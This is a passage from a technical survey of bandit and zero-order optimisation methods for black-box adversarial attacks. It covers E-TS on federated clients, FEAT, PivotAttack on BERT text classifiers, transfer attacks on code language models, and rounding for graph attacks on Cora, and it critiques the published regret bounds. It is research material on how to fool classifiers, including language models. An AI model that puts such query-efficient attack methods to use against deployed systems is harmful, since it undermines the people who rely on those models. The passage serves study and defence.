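Thompson sampling explores by drawing random numbers instead of adding a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution, tries the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result.

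One version uses a normal distribution centred on the observed average, with variance 1/(n + 1). After the six tries above, two per edit, the averages are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.15, and each distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.58. The next three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Edit tried | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.44 | A, reward 0.50 | A: 0.50 |
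| 8 | 0.35 | 0.93 | −0.20 | B, reward 0.60 | B: 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.80 | C, reward 0.20 | C: 0.17 |

In round 7, C had a 29% chance of a higher draw than B. If both edits kept their averages through 99 tries each, that chance would be below 0.1%. Exploration fades as evidence accumulates, and here too the number of tries each worse arm gets grows only with log T.

### Every permitted set as an arm

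Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, made every permitted set of clients an arm. In vertical federated learning, the clients are organisations that hold different data about the same cases. A bank might know a customer's payments and a shop her purchases. Each of the M clients turns its data into a vector and sends it to a server, which combines the vectors and returns class probabilities. The attacker doesn't know any of the models but can tamper with the vectors of C clients in transit. With seven clients and C = 2, there are 21 possible pairs.

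Each round of this bandit takes many queries. After picking a set of clients, the attacker searches for damaging changes to their vectors, using up to 2,000 queries for each input. Her reward is the fraction of a batch on which she succeeds. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, a batch has 128 inputs, so a round can take 256,000 queries. Because T counts rounds, we can learn little about the number of queries from a regret bound in T. The rewards vary randomly, as the bandit methods assume, because each round uses new inputs and the search for changes is random.

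To reduce exploration, Yao and colleagues drop arms whose highest rewards are too low. An arm is competitive, and is kept, if its highest reward so far, averaged over the rounds, is expected to be at least the best arm's average reward. The attacker does not know these quantities, so the method, E-TS, estimates them.

1. In a number of warm-up rounds, the attacker uses ordinary Thompson sampling on all arms.
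2. After that, she starts each round by finding the leader, the arm with the highest average among those with at least their even share of the tries.
3. For every arm, she takes the record (the highest reward so far) as it stood after each of its tries, and averages these values. She sets aside the arms for which the result is below the leader's average.
4. She uses Thompson sampling on the arms that remain.

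After nine tries in the spam example, B leads with an average of 0.60. C's record has been 0.20 from the start, so C drops out. A's record has been 0.60 from the start, which is just enough for A to stay in.

The theorem of Yao and colleagues bounds the expected regret by

D · O(log T) + (N − D) · O(1),

where N is the number of arms and D the number of competitive ones. Ordinary Thompson sampling has a logarithmic term for all N arms.

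They tested the attack on six datasets of tables, images and text. It succeeded on 38% to 99% of inputs when it aimed for a particular wrong class, and on 41% to 99% when any wrong class would do. The choice of clients mattered a good deal, and E-TS found the best set faster than ordinary Thompson sampling. In one run on FashionMNIST it first settled on the wrong pair, but after 140 rounds it consistently chose the best one, while ordinary Thompson sampling was still trying others. E-TS also did better than ordinary Thompson sampling with 120, 378, 560 and 3,276 arms, and its lead grew with the number of arms. (For 11,440 and 12,870 arms, Yao and colleagues drew the rewards from a random-number generator and attacked no model.)

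The bound is much weaker than it looks, because its O(1) terms do not grow with T but can still grow with the number of arms, N. In the proof, the limit on how many times a non-competitive arm is tried includes the term 4N/Δ², where Δ is the arm's gap. For a gap of 0.5, this term is 336 rounds with 21 arms and about 52,000 with 3,276, and it is added once for every non-competitive arm. The limit for a competitive arm includes a term that grows with N².

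The proof also assumes that the warm-up tries each arm at least twice. Yao and colleagues used 80 warm-up rounds on FashionMNIST, which is enough for 21 arms if the tries are spread evenly. Real-Sim, which is split among ten clients, has 45 pairs, so its 50 warm-up rounds cannot cover each pair twice. The larger search spaces would need at least 240, 756, 1,120 and 6,552 rounds. Yao and colleagues give no figure for these spaces other than their default of 80, although their appendix recommends two to five rounds per arm.

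A short warm-up leaves the theorem's assumption unmet and can also exclude the best arm. In the published algorithm, an arm with no tries has a record of zero, so it drops out as soon as the warm-up ends and does not return while the leader's average is positive. If the attacker really had 80 warm-up rounds for 3,276 arms, she would choose among at most 80 of them, and the chance that these included the best one would be about 2.4%. She could still settle quickly on a fairly good set, which may be why E-TS did so well in the comparison. The same flaw would explain why E-TS settled on a pair that was not the best when it had only 20 warm-up rounds for the 21 pairs on FashionMNIST. With 200 or 1,000 rounds, its advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling shrank.

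The published proof also has a gap, so it does not establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true. One step has to show that the attacker tries the best arm often enough. It bounds the chance of missing that arm in any one round by a sum over the other N − 1 arms, then applies an inequality that is valid only if the sum is at most (N − 1)/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, each of those arms adds more than 2 to the sum even in the most favourable case, so the inequality never applies. The limits for competitive and non-competitive arms both depend on this inequality. More tries per arm would make the sum smaller, but with 21 arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, the same argument would need about 7,500 tries of every arm.

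An attack on one paper in Cora lacks the randomness that makes Thompson sampling useful. Each set's record equals its average, so every set worse than the best is non-competitive. The method also treats arms as unrelated, so the attacker just tries the sets one by one.

### Every single change as an arm

When each arm is a single change, the attacker builds a set of changes one at a time. According to *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026), MAB-Malware (2020) modifies a malicious file in this way until a classifier labels it benign or the budget runs out. It treats the modifications as independent. Afterwards, it retests each one and removes those the attack does not need. This step makes the set smaller, but it cannot find a combination that the bandit missed.

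Bao and colleagues' method, FEAT, treats each categorical feature as an arm. One of their datasets consists of network-attack reports with 20 log entries each. An attacker can replace each entry with any of 1,103 others, so there are about 22,000 ways to make even a single replacement. FEAT therefore ranks the features before it starts the bandit.

To rank the features, it treats the zeros and ones that encode them as numbers between zero and one, computes the gradient of the model's output, and keeps the L features with the largest gradients. Bao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that uses the gradient to bound how far a change can move the output. The bound is only an upper limit, so a feature with a large gradient may still have a small effect.

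The bandit then runs on the L features. The reward is one minus the margin loss of the altered input, so it lies between 0 and 2, and a reward above 1 means that the attack has succeeded. A feature with average reward m and variance V after n tries has the score

m + √(αV ln t / n) + (ln t)/n,

where α controls how much the attacker explores. Unlike UCB1, this score gives a larger bonus to features whose rewards vary more. Suppose that α = 4, and that after ten tries two features have had five each. One has an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.01, and its score is 0.80 + 0.14 + 0.46 = 1.40. The other has an average of 0.75 and a variance of 0.09. Its score is 0.75 + 0.41 + 0.46 = 1.62, so the attacker changes that feature next. After a few rounds, FEAT computes the gradients again and restarts the bandit with a new selection of features.

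Bao and colleagues bound the expected regret after T rounds by a sum over the L features, in which each feature contributes

8(V/Δ + 2) log T + αΔ/(α − 2).

Here V is the true variance of the feature's reward, and Δ is the gap between its average reward and that of the best single feature. The bound therefore compares the attacker with someone who always changes the best single feature, rather than with someone who knows the best combination, which is the hard part to find.

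In the formula-checking network with three possible links, no single link changes the loss, so all three arms are equally good. An attacker who tries only single links has zero regret by this measure but never succeeds, even though any two links together would change the label.

The theorem also requires each feature's reward to have a fixed distribution. In FEAT the changes accumulate, so the reward for changing a feature depends on what the attacker has already changed. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this drift and restart the bandit partly because of it. They describe the rewards between restarts as approximately stable, "though lack of proof". As evidence, they report that the standard deviation of the reward stayed below 1% of its average over about six rounds for the ten most sensitive features. This supports the approximation for those features but does not extend the theorem to combinations.

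Another problem is that the regret bound does not explain FEAT's effectiveness. FEAT worked best with five or six rounds between restarts, and at T = 6 a single feature contributes at least 16 ln 6 ≈ 29 to the bound. Since rewards lie between 0 and 2, the regret over six rounds cannot exceed 12, so the bound gives no information. The bound also requires α to be greater than 2, yet FEAT did almost as well at α = 2, where the bound is infinite. On Yelp reviews with a budget of six words, for example, it succeeded 95% of the time at α = 2 and 96% at α = 4.

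FEAT uses the model's gradients, so it is not a query-based attack. Its variant FEAT-B picks the L features at random instead and needs only the model's scores. The table compares both with a greedy search that, like FEAT-B, uses only scores, and that adds the most damaging feature at each step. The query counts are averages per input and exclude FEAT's gradient computations.

| Data and budget | FEAT (reads gradients) | FEAT-B (scores only) | Greedy search (scores only) |
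|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 6 words | 97%, 887 queries | 90%, 2,057 queries | 97%, 24,000 queries |
| Network-attack reports, 5 entries | 92%, 111 queries | 74%, 2,500 queries | 80%, 37,000 queries |
| Malware, 14 features | 91%, 5,923 queries | 87%, 9,959 queries | 88%, 213,256 queries |
| Health records, 6 features | 94%, 20 queries | 94%, 7,108 queries | 84%, 58,000 queries |

FEAT-B needed 8 to 21 times fewer queries than greedy search, but it succeeded less often on three of the four datasets, by one to seven percentage points. This greedy search used many queries because at each step it combined every candidate feature with every subset of the features already changed, so the number of queries roughly doubled with each change. On the Yelp reviews, TextFooler, a method designed for text, succeeded 88% of the time with only 167 queries.

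FEAT-B did worst on the network-attack reports, probably because one feature dominates there. Changing that feature alone moved the model's output by more than 0.5 on average, while no other feature moved it by more than 0.2. A random selection that leaves it out contains only features with much smaller effects. The problem is easy for a single-change bandit when it can find such a feature, since the best single change then produces most of the possible effect on the output.

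### Recent attacks on text and code

An attacker can also combine the two approaches by building sets of words one word at a time. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this against text classifiers, using label feedback. It looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that keeps the predicted label from changing. At each stage, each arm is the current set plus one more word. To try an arm, the attacker keeps its words, randomly alters the others, and checks whether the label stays the same. The model is fixed, but the random alterations make the result vary, so the attacker learns more by trying an arm repeatedly. In one film review, the word "great" alone did not keep the label stable enough, but "great" and "character" together did. Once the attack has a pivot set, it replaces those words with similar ones.

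This keeps the list of arms short. A film review in their data averages 18 words, so finding a set of two takes 18 arms in the first stage and 17 in the second, compared with 153 if every pair were an arm. The search uses fewer arms because it chooses greedily, but it can therefore miss a pair whose words have no visible effect separately.

Liang and colleagues choose within each stage using KL-LUCB, a bandit method that aims to identify the best arm instead of keeping regret low. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rate at which the chosen set of words preserves the label is at most ε below the best set's rate. They set ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.9 with a probability of at least 15%. If the best set always preserved the label, a set that preserved it 10% of the time would qualify. Even with much smaller ε and δ, the guarantee would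 cover only how often the label is preserved when the words stay in the text, but the attack needs the label to change when it replaces them.

The bandit seems to help in practice. With 300 queries, the full attack succeeded on 49.8% of film reviews and 15.2% of Yelp reviews. Without the bandit, the figures were 46.3% and 13.6%. With 100 queries against the language model BERT, the full attack succeeded on 47.5% of film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven rival methods. On Yelp reviews, it tied with the best rival at 9.7%. Those reviews average 133 words and the bandit may use at most 80 of the 100 queries, so the first stage usually has more arms than queries.

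Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, attacked models that classify program code. Their method runs UCB1 separately at each important position in a program, with six kinds of harmless insertion as the arms. The target model gives no feedback, so the attacker computes the rewards with a different model she can access and hopes that the result also fools the target. The attack succeeded up to 64% of the time against large language models for code.

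The "theoretical convergence guarantees" that Li and Tang claim for UCB1 apply only to the rewards it receives, which here come from the attacker's own model. They don't cover whether an insertion that works on that model also works on the target. Li and Tang found a surprisingly low correlation between the positions that matter most in one model and those that matter most in another.

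## Gradient descent from query answers alone

When every set of links is a separate arm, trying one set gives no information about the others. A gradient, by contrast, gives the slope of the loss for all 2,708 possible links at once. An attacker who sees only the model's answers cannot compute a gradient, but she can estimate one if she is allowed to change a link by a fraction of a step.

To allow such changes, she relaxes the perturbation vector, replacing each zero or one with a number between zero and one. If x_u is the relaxed entry for paper u, the link between v and u gets the weight a_u + (1 − 2a_u)x_u. With x_u = 0.3, an absent link gets a weight of 0.3, and the weight of a present link drops from 1 to 0.7. The permitted vectors now form the set S of all x whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most B. This set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between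 any two of its points. A graph network can compute a loss for every x in S, because its weighted sums also work with fractional weights.

### One step of the method

*Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2008; first presented in 2005) introduced bandit gradient descent, which runs gradient descent with a single function value per step. The attacker keeps a current point y, the centre of her search, and repeats five operations.

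1. She draws a direction u, a vector of length 1, uniformly at random.
2. She queries the point y + δu, a small distance δ from the centre, and computes the loss there.
3. She multiplies u by this loss and by N/δ. The result is her estimate of the gradient.
4. She subtracts η times the estimate from the centre, where η is the step size.
5. If the new centre lies outside (1 − α)S, a copy of S shrunk towards its middle by a small fraction α, she replaces it with the nearest point of the copy. This keeps the next query inside S.

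Suppose there are only two possible links, the centre is (0.5, 0.5), δ = 0.1 and η = 0.01. The attacker draws u = (0.6, 0.8), queries (0.56, 0.58) and gets a loss of 0.30. Her gradient estimate is 0.30 × 2/0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), so she moves the centre to (0.464, 0.452).

If the loss at the opposite point, (0.44, 0.42), is 0.34, she has moved the wrong way. If she had drawn the opposite direction, the centre would have moved 0.068 towards the lower loss instead of 0.060 away from it. Both draws are equally likely, so on average the centre moves 0.004 in the right direction. Single steps are mostly noise, and the method relies on the noise cancelling out over many steps.

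### Why one answer is enough

With a single link, u is either +1 or −1. The estimate is L(y + δ)/δ in one case and −L(y − δ)/δ in the other, so its average is

(L(y + δ) − L(y − δ)) / (2δ).

This is the exact slope of a smoothed loss, L̂(y), which is the average of L over the interval from y − δ to y + δ. Moving the interval a tiny distance h to the right adds a strip of area h × L(y + δ) at one end and removes a strip of area h × L(y − δ) at the other. Dividing the difference by h and by the interval's length, 2δ, gives the expression above.

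For L(x) = x² at y = 0.5 with δ = 0.1, the two possible estimates are 0.36/0.1 = 3.6 and −0.16/0.1 = −1.6. Their average is 1, the correct slope. With δ = 0.01, the average is still 1, but the estimates are 26.01 and −24.01. A smaller δ brings the smoothed loss closer to the real one but makes the estimates much noisier.

In N dimensions, L̂(y) is the average of L over a ball of radius δ around y, and the identity becomes

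E[(N/δ) L(y + δu) u] = ∇L̂(y),

where E is the average over random directions u and ∇ is the gradient. The proof again compares what the ball gains at the front with what it loses at the back, and N/δ is the ratio of the ball's surface area to its volume. The identity holds even where L has kinks, as it does in networks with ReLU units.

To see why the factor N is needed, suppose L is linear with gradient g. A query then reveals only the slope along u. Multiplying that slope by u gives g/N on average, so the attacker has to scale it up by N, which also scales up the noise. If the loss always lies between −C and C, an estimate can be as long as NC/δ. Here C is 1 for the margin loss and is unrelated to the cost limit in the threat model. On Cora with δ = 0.01, this bound is 270,800.

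### The regret bound

The search starts at the origin, which we place in the middle of S. We assume that S contains a ball of radius r around the origin and lies within a ball of radius R. The regret bound has three parts.

The descent term covers gradient descent on the smoothed loss. Let x* be the best point of the shrunken set. After a step with estimate g, the squared distance between the centre and x* is at most

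‖y − x*‖² − 2η g·(y − x*) + η²‖g‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, so the average of g·(y − x*) is at least L̂(y) − L̂(x*). When the centre is bad, a step therefore tends to move it closer to x*. The squared distance to x* starts at no more than R² and can't fall below zero, which limits the attacker's total excess loss. Over T steps, this total is at most R²/(2η) + ηTG²/2, where G = NC/δ is the maximum length of a gradient estimate. Choosing η = R/(G√T) makes the bound RG√T, which equals RNC√T/δ.

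The smoothing error arises because the attacker's regret depends on L, not on L̂. The two differ by at most δC_L at any point, where C_L is the Lipschitz constant. This difference counts twice, at the centre and at x*. The query point is also a distance δ from the centre, which adds at most another δC_L. Over T queries, the error is at most 3δC_L T.

The shrinkage cost comes from keeping the centre in (1 − α)S. If x is the best point of S, then (1 − α)x lies in the shrunken set. By convexity, its loss is at most αL(0) + (1 − α)L(x), which exceeds L(x) by no more than 2αC. Over T queries, the cost is at most 2αCT. Altogether,

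expected regret ≤ RNC√T/δ + 3δC_L T + 2αCT.

Every query stays inside S if α = δ/r. The smoothing error and the shrinkage cost then add up to δ(3C_L + 2C/r)T, which grows with δ, while the descent term falls. The sum is smallest when the two amounts are equal, at

δ = T^(−1/4) √(RNC / (3C_L + 2C/r)),

and the bound becomes

2 √(RNC(3C_L + 2C/r)) · T^(3/4).

If R, r, C and C_L stay fixed, the regret is of order √N · T^(3/4). Flaxman and colleagues state the bound with 3C/r in place of 2C/r. In *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, Lattimore (2024) gives a simpler bound for losses between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, on a set that contains a ball of radius 1. The regret is then at most 2√3 · √(DN) · T^(3/4), where D is the greatest distance between two points of the set.

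Flaxman and colleagues also prove a bound of order T^(5/6) without a Lipschitz assumption. A bounded convex function can be very steep only near the edge of its domain, and the shrunken set stays away from the edge. (Their theorem gives this bound a constant of 3, but the values in their proof lead to 3 × 12^(1/3), or about 6.9.)

### What the bound assumes

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Relaxed attack on Cora |
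|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | limits the descent term and the shrinkage cost | usually false for a trained network |
| Lipschitz constant C_L | limits the smoothing error | some constant exists, but it may be large |
| Loss between −C and C | limits the length of the estimates | true, with C = 1 |
| Ball of radius r inside S, and S inside a ball of radius R | keeps queries in S and limits the distance to x* | r ≈ 0.0018, R ≈ 2.2 |
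| Fractional queries with score feedback | nearly every query is fractional, and the estimate needs its loss | only if the model accepts weighted links |
| Losses that do not react to earlier queries | makes the estimates unbiased | true for a fixed model |
| T known in advance and large enough | sets δ and η, and keeps α below 1 | about 10¹² queries, unless C_L is very large |

An attacker limited to whole links cannot query y + δu, so the bound does not cover her attack unless she finds a substitute for fractional queries.

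Convexity matters most because it rules out hidden sets. Without it, guarantees weaken quickly as the dimension grows. *Contextual Non-Convex Bandit Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2026) considers a related problem in which the learner sees context before each choice. Its regret bound for Lipschitz policies is of order T^(1 − 1/(d + m)), where d and m are the dimensions of the choice and the context. If d + m were 2,708, halving the bound on average regret would take 2^2,708 times as many queries.

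The size of the ball inside S affects how the bound depends on N. Since the 2,708 entries can sum to at most 5, the middle of S is very close to zero in every coordinate. The largest ball that fits has radius r = B/(N + √N), or about 0.0018. This makes 2C/r about 1,100, which is larger than 3C_L unless C_L exceeds about 370. Because r shrinks roughly like B/N, the bound for a fixed budget grows in proportion to N rather than √N.

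Flaxman and colleagues suggest first stretching S into a rounder shape. For a general convex set, this also gives a bound proportional to N, namely 6N(√(C C_L R) + C)T^(3/4). Lattimore describes a better option, which replaces the ball around the centre with an ellipsoid that adapts to the nearby edges of S. For losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most 1 + 4(ϑ log T)^(1/4) √N T^(3/4), with no Lipschitz assumption. For a set defined by linear inequalities, ϑ can be the number of inequalities, here 2N + 1 = 5,417, so the bound grows roughly like N^(3/4).

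### One answer or two per step

In the example with L(x) = x², the estimates were 3.6 and −1.6 although the slope was only 1. Most of their size came from the level of the loss, which says nothing about its slope. An attacker can remove the level by querying on both sides of the centre and using the two-point estimate

(N/(2δ)) (L(y + δu) − L(y − δu)) u.

The two-point estimate has the same average as the one-point estimate, and in the example it equals 1 whichever direction the attacker draws. The two losses differ by at most 2δC_L, so the estimate's length is at most NC_L, however small δ is. She can therefore make δ tiny, which nearly eliminates the smoothing error and the shrinkage cost. The descent term is then at most RNC_L√T, which is a lower power of T than before.

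*An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Shamir, 2015) reduced the factor N to √N. In high dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the two losses usually differ by much less than 2δC_L. Shamir showed that the average squared length of the estimate is of order N·C_L² rather than N²·C_L². This gives regret of order C_L R√(NT), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for Lipschitz convex losses. Using two queries per step halves the number of steps, but this changes only the constant.

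This result requires symmetric queries. Earlier methods queried y and y + δu. If the loss is the distance from the origin and y is the origin, this one-sided estimate has length N for every direction u, while the symmetric estimate is zero.

Flaxman and colleagues needed the one-point estimate because they allowed the loss to change after every query, so no two answers described the same function. When the model is fixed and answers without noise, the attacker should instead use the difference between two answers. At 10,000 queries, the one-point regret bound, √N · T^(3/4), is ten times the two-point bound, √(NT), before constants.

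Rounding, like noise, weakens the case for two-point estimates. If a model reports probabilities to two decimal places, each margin loss can be wrong by 0.01, and the difference between two of them by 0.02. With δ = 0.001, dividing by 2δ turns this into a slope error of 10, before the attacker multiplies by N. She has to choose a larger δ and accept more smoothing error.

### Better bounds since 2005

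Researchers took a few years to reach Shamir's rate. According to *Bandit Convex Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2019), Agarwal and colleagues introduced two-point feedback in 2010 and obtained regret of order N²√T.

With one answer per step, the main question was whether the T^(3/4) regret bound could be lowered to √T. Lattimore shows that the exponent falls to 2/3 if the gradient changes gradually, and to 1/2 if the loss also has some minimum curvature everywhere. For general convex losses, *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) established √T regret in one dimension.

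*Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) recounts what followed the 2015 proof, which gave no algorithm. The first algorithm with √T regret came in 2016, but its bound grew exponentially with N. Also in 2016, Hu and colleagues showed that a closer analysis of the 2005 method could not prove √T regret if it used only the usual limits on the bias and variance of the gradient estimates. The first polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret and a polynomial dependence on N came in 2017.

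The table compares the leading terms of these bounds with √N · T^(3/4), ignoring constants, logarithms and the shape of the set.

| Year | Answers per step | Regret | Queries needed to beat √N · T^(3/4) when N = 2,708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | two | N² √T | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2015 | two | √(NT) | 2 |
| 2017 | one | N^(21/2) √T | 10¹³⁷ |
| 2020 | one | N^(5/2) √T, with no algorithm | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2024 | one | N^(7/2) √T | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
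| 2026 | one | N^(3/2) √T | 5 × 10¹³ |

Lattimore calls the 2017 algorithm near-impossible to implement and says that one of the earliest methods would have lower regret in almost all normal situations. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, proved that the 2005 rate is the best possible with noisy answers over a certain range of T.

The last row is the result of Bakhtiari and colleagues, from November 2026. Their algorithm also makes one query per step, but draws it from a bell-shaped distribution around the centre. It uses the answer to estimate the slope and curvature of the smoothed loss, and narrows the distribution in directions where the loss curves strongly. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound is purely theoretical at the size of Cora. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret of any method is at most T. With the theorem's logarithmic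 factors included and its one unspecified constant set to 1, the new bound falls below T only when T exceeds 10⁵².

Other researchers look for lower regret when the losses change little between rounds. *Improved Dimension Dependence for Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Variation* (Yu, Yan and Zhao, February 2026) proves a two-point bound of order N^(3/2) √V_T, improving on the previous best of N² √V_T. The gradient variation V_T is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest squared change in the gradient at any point from one round to the next.

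The algorithm, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2013, tests one coordinate per round and stores the last slope it measured for each. It uses the stored slopes to predict the gradient, so each new measurement only has to correct one of them. If the loss has barely changed, the correction is small and adds little noise. However, each coordinate is tested only about once in N rounds, and changes accumulate in the meantime. Yu and colleagues obtained the better bound by analysing these gaps more carefully.

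For a fixed model, V_T is zero. The stated rate requires V_T to be at least of order N, so it does not directly apply, but a fixed model is easier to attack. If the loss is convex and its gradient changes gradually, the attacker can measure the whole gradient with N + 1 queries and take an ordinary descent step. The excess loss after k such steps is of order 1/k, so the regret grows only as N log T. Yu and colleagues also assume a gradually changing gradient, which a network with ReLU units may not have.

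*Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Efficient Communication* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both of the original estimators in a method for networks of learners that exchange compressed messages. The method's regret grows like √N · T^(3/4) with one answer per round and like N√T with two.

### Carrying a gradient guess from step to step

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) brought bandit optimisation into research on image attacks. Its main target was Inception v3, a classifier that takes 268,203 numbers as input and was trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Measuring the slope for each number separately would take 268,204 queries for a single gradient.

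An attacker can succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues found that if a random 20% of the gradient's signs are correct and the rest are random, a single step along those signs fools the classifier on more than 60% of images. The best earlier attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), estimated the gradient from differences along random directions. It started from scratch at every step, even though successive gradients along its path had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

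The bandit chooses a guess of the gradient, v, and carries it from step to step. The attacker first moves the image a short distance along v. She then draws a random vector u and queries two images, one shifted along v + δu and the other along v − δu. If the classification loss is higher for the first, adding some of u improves the guess, so she changes v by a multiple of u proportional to the difference in loss, adding it in this case and subtracting it if the loss is lower. Each pair of queries corrects the guess a little, so it never has to be exactly right.

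A second version also uses the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. It keeps one number for each k × k tile of pixels, which shortens the guess by a factor of k².

The test used 10,000 images with at most 10,000 queries each. The results are for the l-infinity constraint, under which no input number may change by more than a fixed amount.

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images on which NES succeeded |
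|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Guess carried over | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Guess carried over, with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Carrying the gradient estimate over from one step to the next alone halved the failures, so the full drop in the failure rate, from 22.2% to 4.6%, depends on the tiles as well as the bandit. The mean number of queries rose slightly because it covers only successful attacks, and the new method also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES had already succeeded, the new method needed 30% fewer queries. An attack on Cora could carry an estimate over in the same way, but it could not use tiles, because Cora's papers are not arranged on a grid where neighbours resemble each other.

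Ilyas and colleagues proved no regret bound for their attack. They did prove that NES is nearly optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, which is why they looked for prior knowledge to exploit. A regret bound in their setting would measure how well the guesses match the gradient, not how low the classifier's margin falls. In 2020, Square Attack outperformed their method with a random search that changes square patches of the image and doesn't estimate the gradient.

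## Turning fractional choices back into binary ones

A relaxed search ends with fractional links, but a citation graph contains only whole ones. Suppose a target has two possible new links, and the network's formula gives the loss

L(x) = |0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5| − 0.05.

The model accepts only four inputs, and none is a successful attack because none has a loss below zero. The loss is 0.45 with no new link, 0.05 with either link alone and 0.45 with both. At x = (½, ½) the loss is −0.05, but the model doesn't accept fractional inputs. The attacker has to round the relaxed solution to zeros and ones, and rounding can reverse all of the reduction in loss that the search achieved.

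### Coin flips and largest values

One way to round is to change each link u at random with probability x_u. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, did this after running gradient descent on the relaxed problem. They drew 20 vectors and kept the best one that met the budget. By changing 5% of Cora's links, they raised the network's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack reached 25.2%. Random rounding can therefore work well, at least for an attacker who has the network's weights and can evaluate all 20 draws without using up queries.

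Coin flips preserve the average of s, because an entry that equals 1 with probability x_u has average x_u, but they do not preserve the average loss. Starting from (½, ½), the four inputs in the example are equally likely, so the average loss is (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45)/4 = 0.25, compared with −0.05 before rounding.

They can also break the budget. If a total weight of 5 is spread thinly over many links, the number of links drawn follows approximately a Poisson distribution with mean 5. The chance of drawing more than five is

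1 − e⁻⁵(1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6 + 5⁴/24 + 5⁵/120) ≈ 0.38.

In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) present an attack that enforces the budget only on average during the search but requires the final draw to meet it. According to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), this attack draws several samples at the end and returns the best.

An attacker can count the links in a draw without a query, so she can discard oversized draws before testing any. Of 20 thinly spread draws, about 12 would be within the link budget, and testing them would use about a quarter of the 50 queries that Wang and colleagues allow by default. However, these draws contain about 3.6 links on average instead of 5, so discarding the rest reduces each link's chance of selection by more than a quarter.

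She can avoid this by making the choices depend on each other. She takes two fractional entries, say 0.3 and 0.4, and moves weight from one to the other until one of them reaches zero or one. Here the result is (0.7, 0) with probability 3/7 and (0, 0.7) with probability 4/7, so each entry's average stays the same. She repeats this until at most one fractional entry is left, then flips a coin for that one. The total never exceeds five. *Submodular Functions* (Dughmi, 2009) describes a related method, pipage rounding, which picks the better direction at each step instead of a random one.

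The other common rule, which Wang and colleagues use, sets the B largest values to one and the rest to zero. It always meets the budget, but it ignores how large those B values are. With B = 2, it rounds (1, 0.01) to (1, 1), which raises the loss in the example from about 0.05 to 0.45. Coin flips would leave out the second link 99% of the time.

The choice between the rules may matter little in practice. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares the attack of Geisler and colleagues with a variant whose projection step greedily keeps the highest-valued changes until they use up the budget. Without further constraints, the two were similarly effective on Cora-ML, another citation graph. However, both attacks use the network's gradients, so the comparison is weak evidence about attacks that learn from query answers.

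### What rounding adds to the regret

If the loss has Lipschitz constant C_L, we can bound the average change that coin flips cause:

E|L(s) − L(x)| ≤ C_L · E‖s − x‖ ≤ C_L √(E‖s − x‖²).

The second step holds because an average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. An entry x_u becomes 1 with probability x_u and 0 otherwise, so its average squared error is

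x_u(1 − x_u)² + (1 − x_u)x_u² = x_u(1 − x_u) ≤ x_u.

The entries of x add up to at most B, so the average squared distance is at most B, and the rounding loss is at most C_L√B per query. This argument doesn't use independence, so it also applies to the method that moves weight between pairs. Keeping the B largest values has the same worst-case bound, because it never moves a point of S by more than √B.

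Lesage-Landry, Taylor and Callaway (2020), in *Online Convex Optimization with Binary Constraints*, derived a bound of this kind for switching air conditioners on and off. Their problem had no budget constraint, so they used x_u(1 − x_u) ≤ ¼, which gives a bound of C_L√N/2. For N = 2,708 this is 26 C_L. A budget of five links lowers it to 2.2 C_L.

They also showed how rounding enters the regret. Let x(t) be the relaxed choice in round t, s(t) its rounded version, and x* the relaxed optimum. Since every permitted binary vector is also a permitted relaxed vector, L(x*) is at most L(s*). The expected regret of the binary choices is therefore at most

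the expected relaxed regret, Σ L(x(t)) − T × L(x*), plus a rounding term of at most C_L√B × T.

The first part of the bound may grow like √T or T^(3/4), but the second part, the rounding term, grows linearly. In the running example on Cora, the observed losses imply that C_L is at least 0.24, which makes the rounding term at least 0.54 per query. An attacker who never changes a link has a regret of 0.52 per query, so the bound is uninformative.

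A cleverer method cannot remove the linear term from regret against the relaxed optimum. The smallest example has one variable and the loss

L(s) = |s − ½|.

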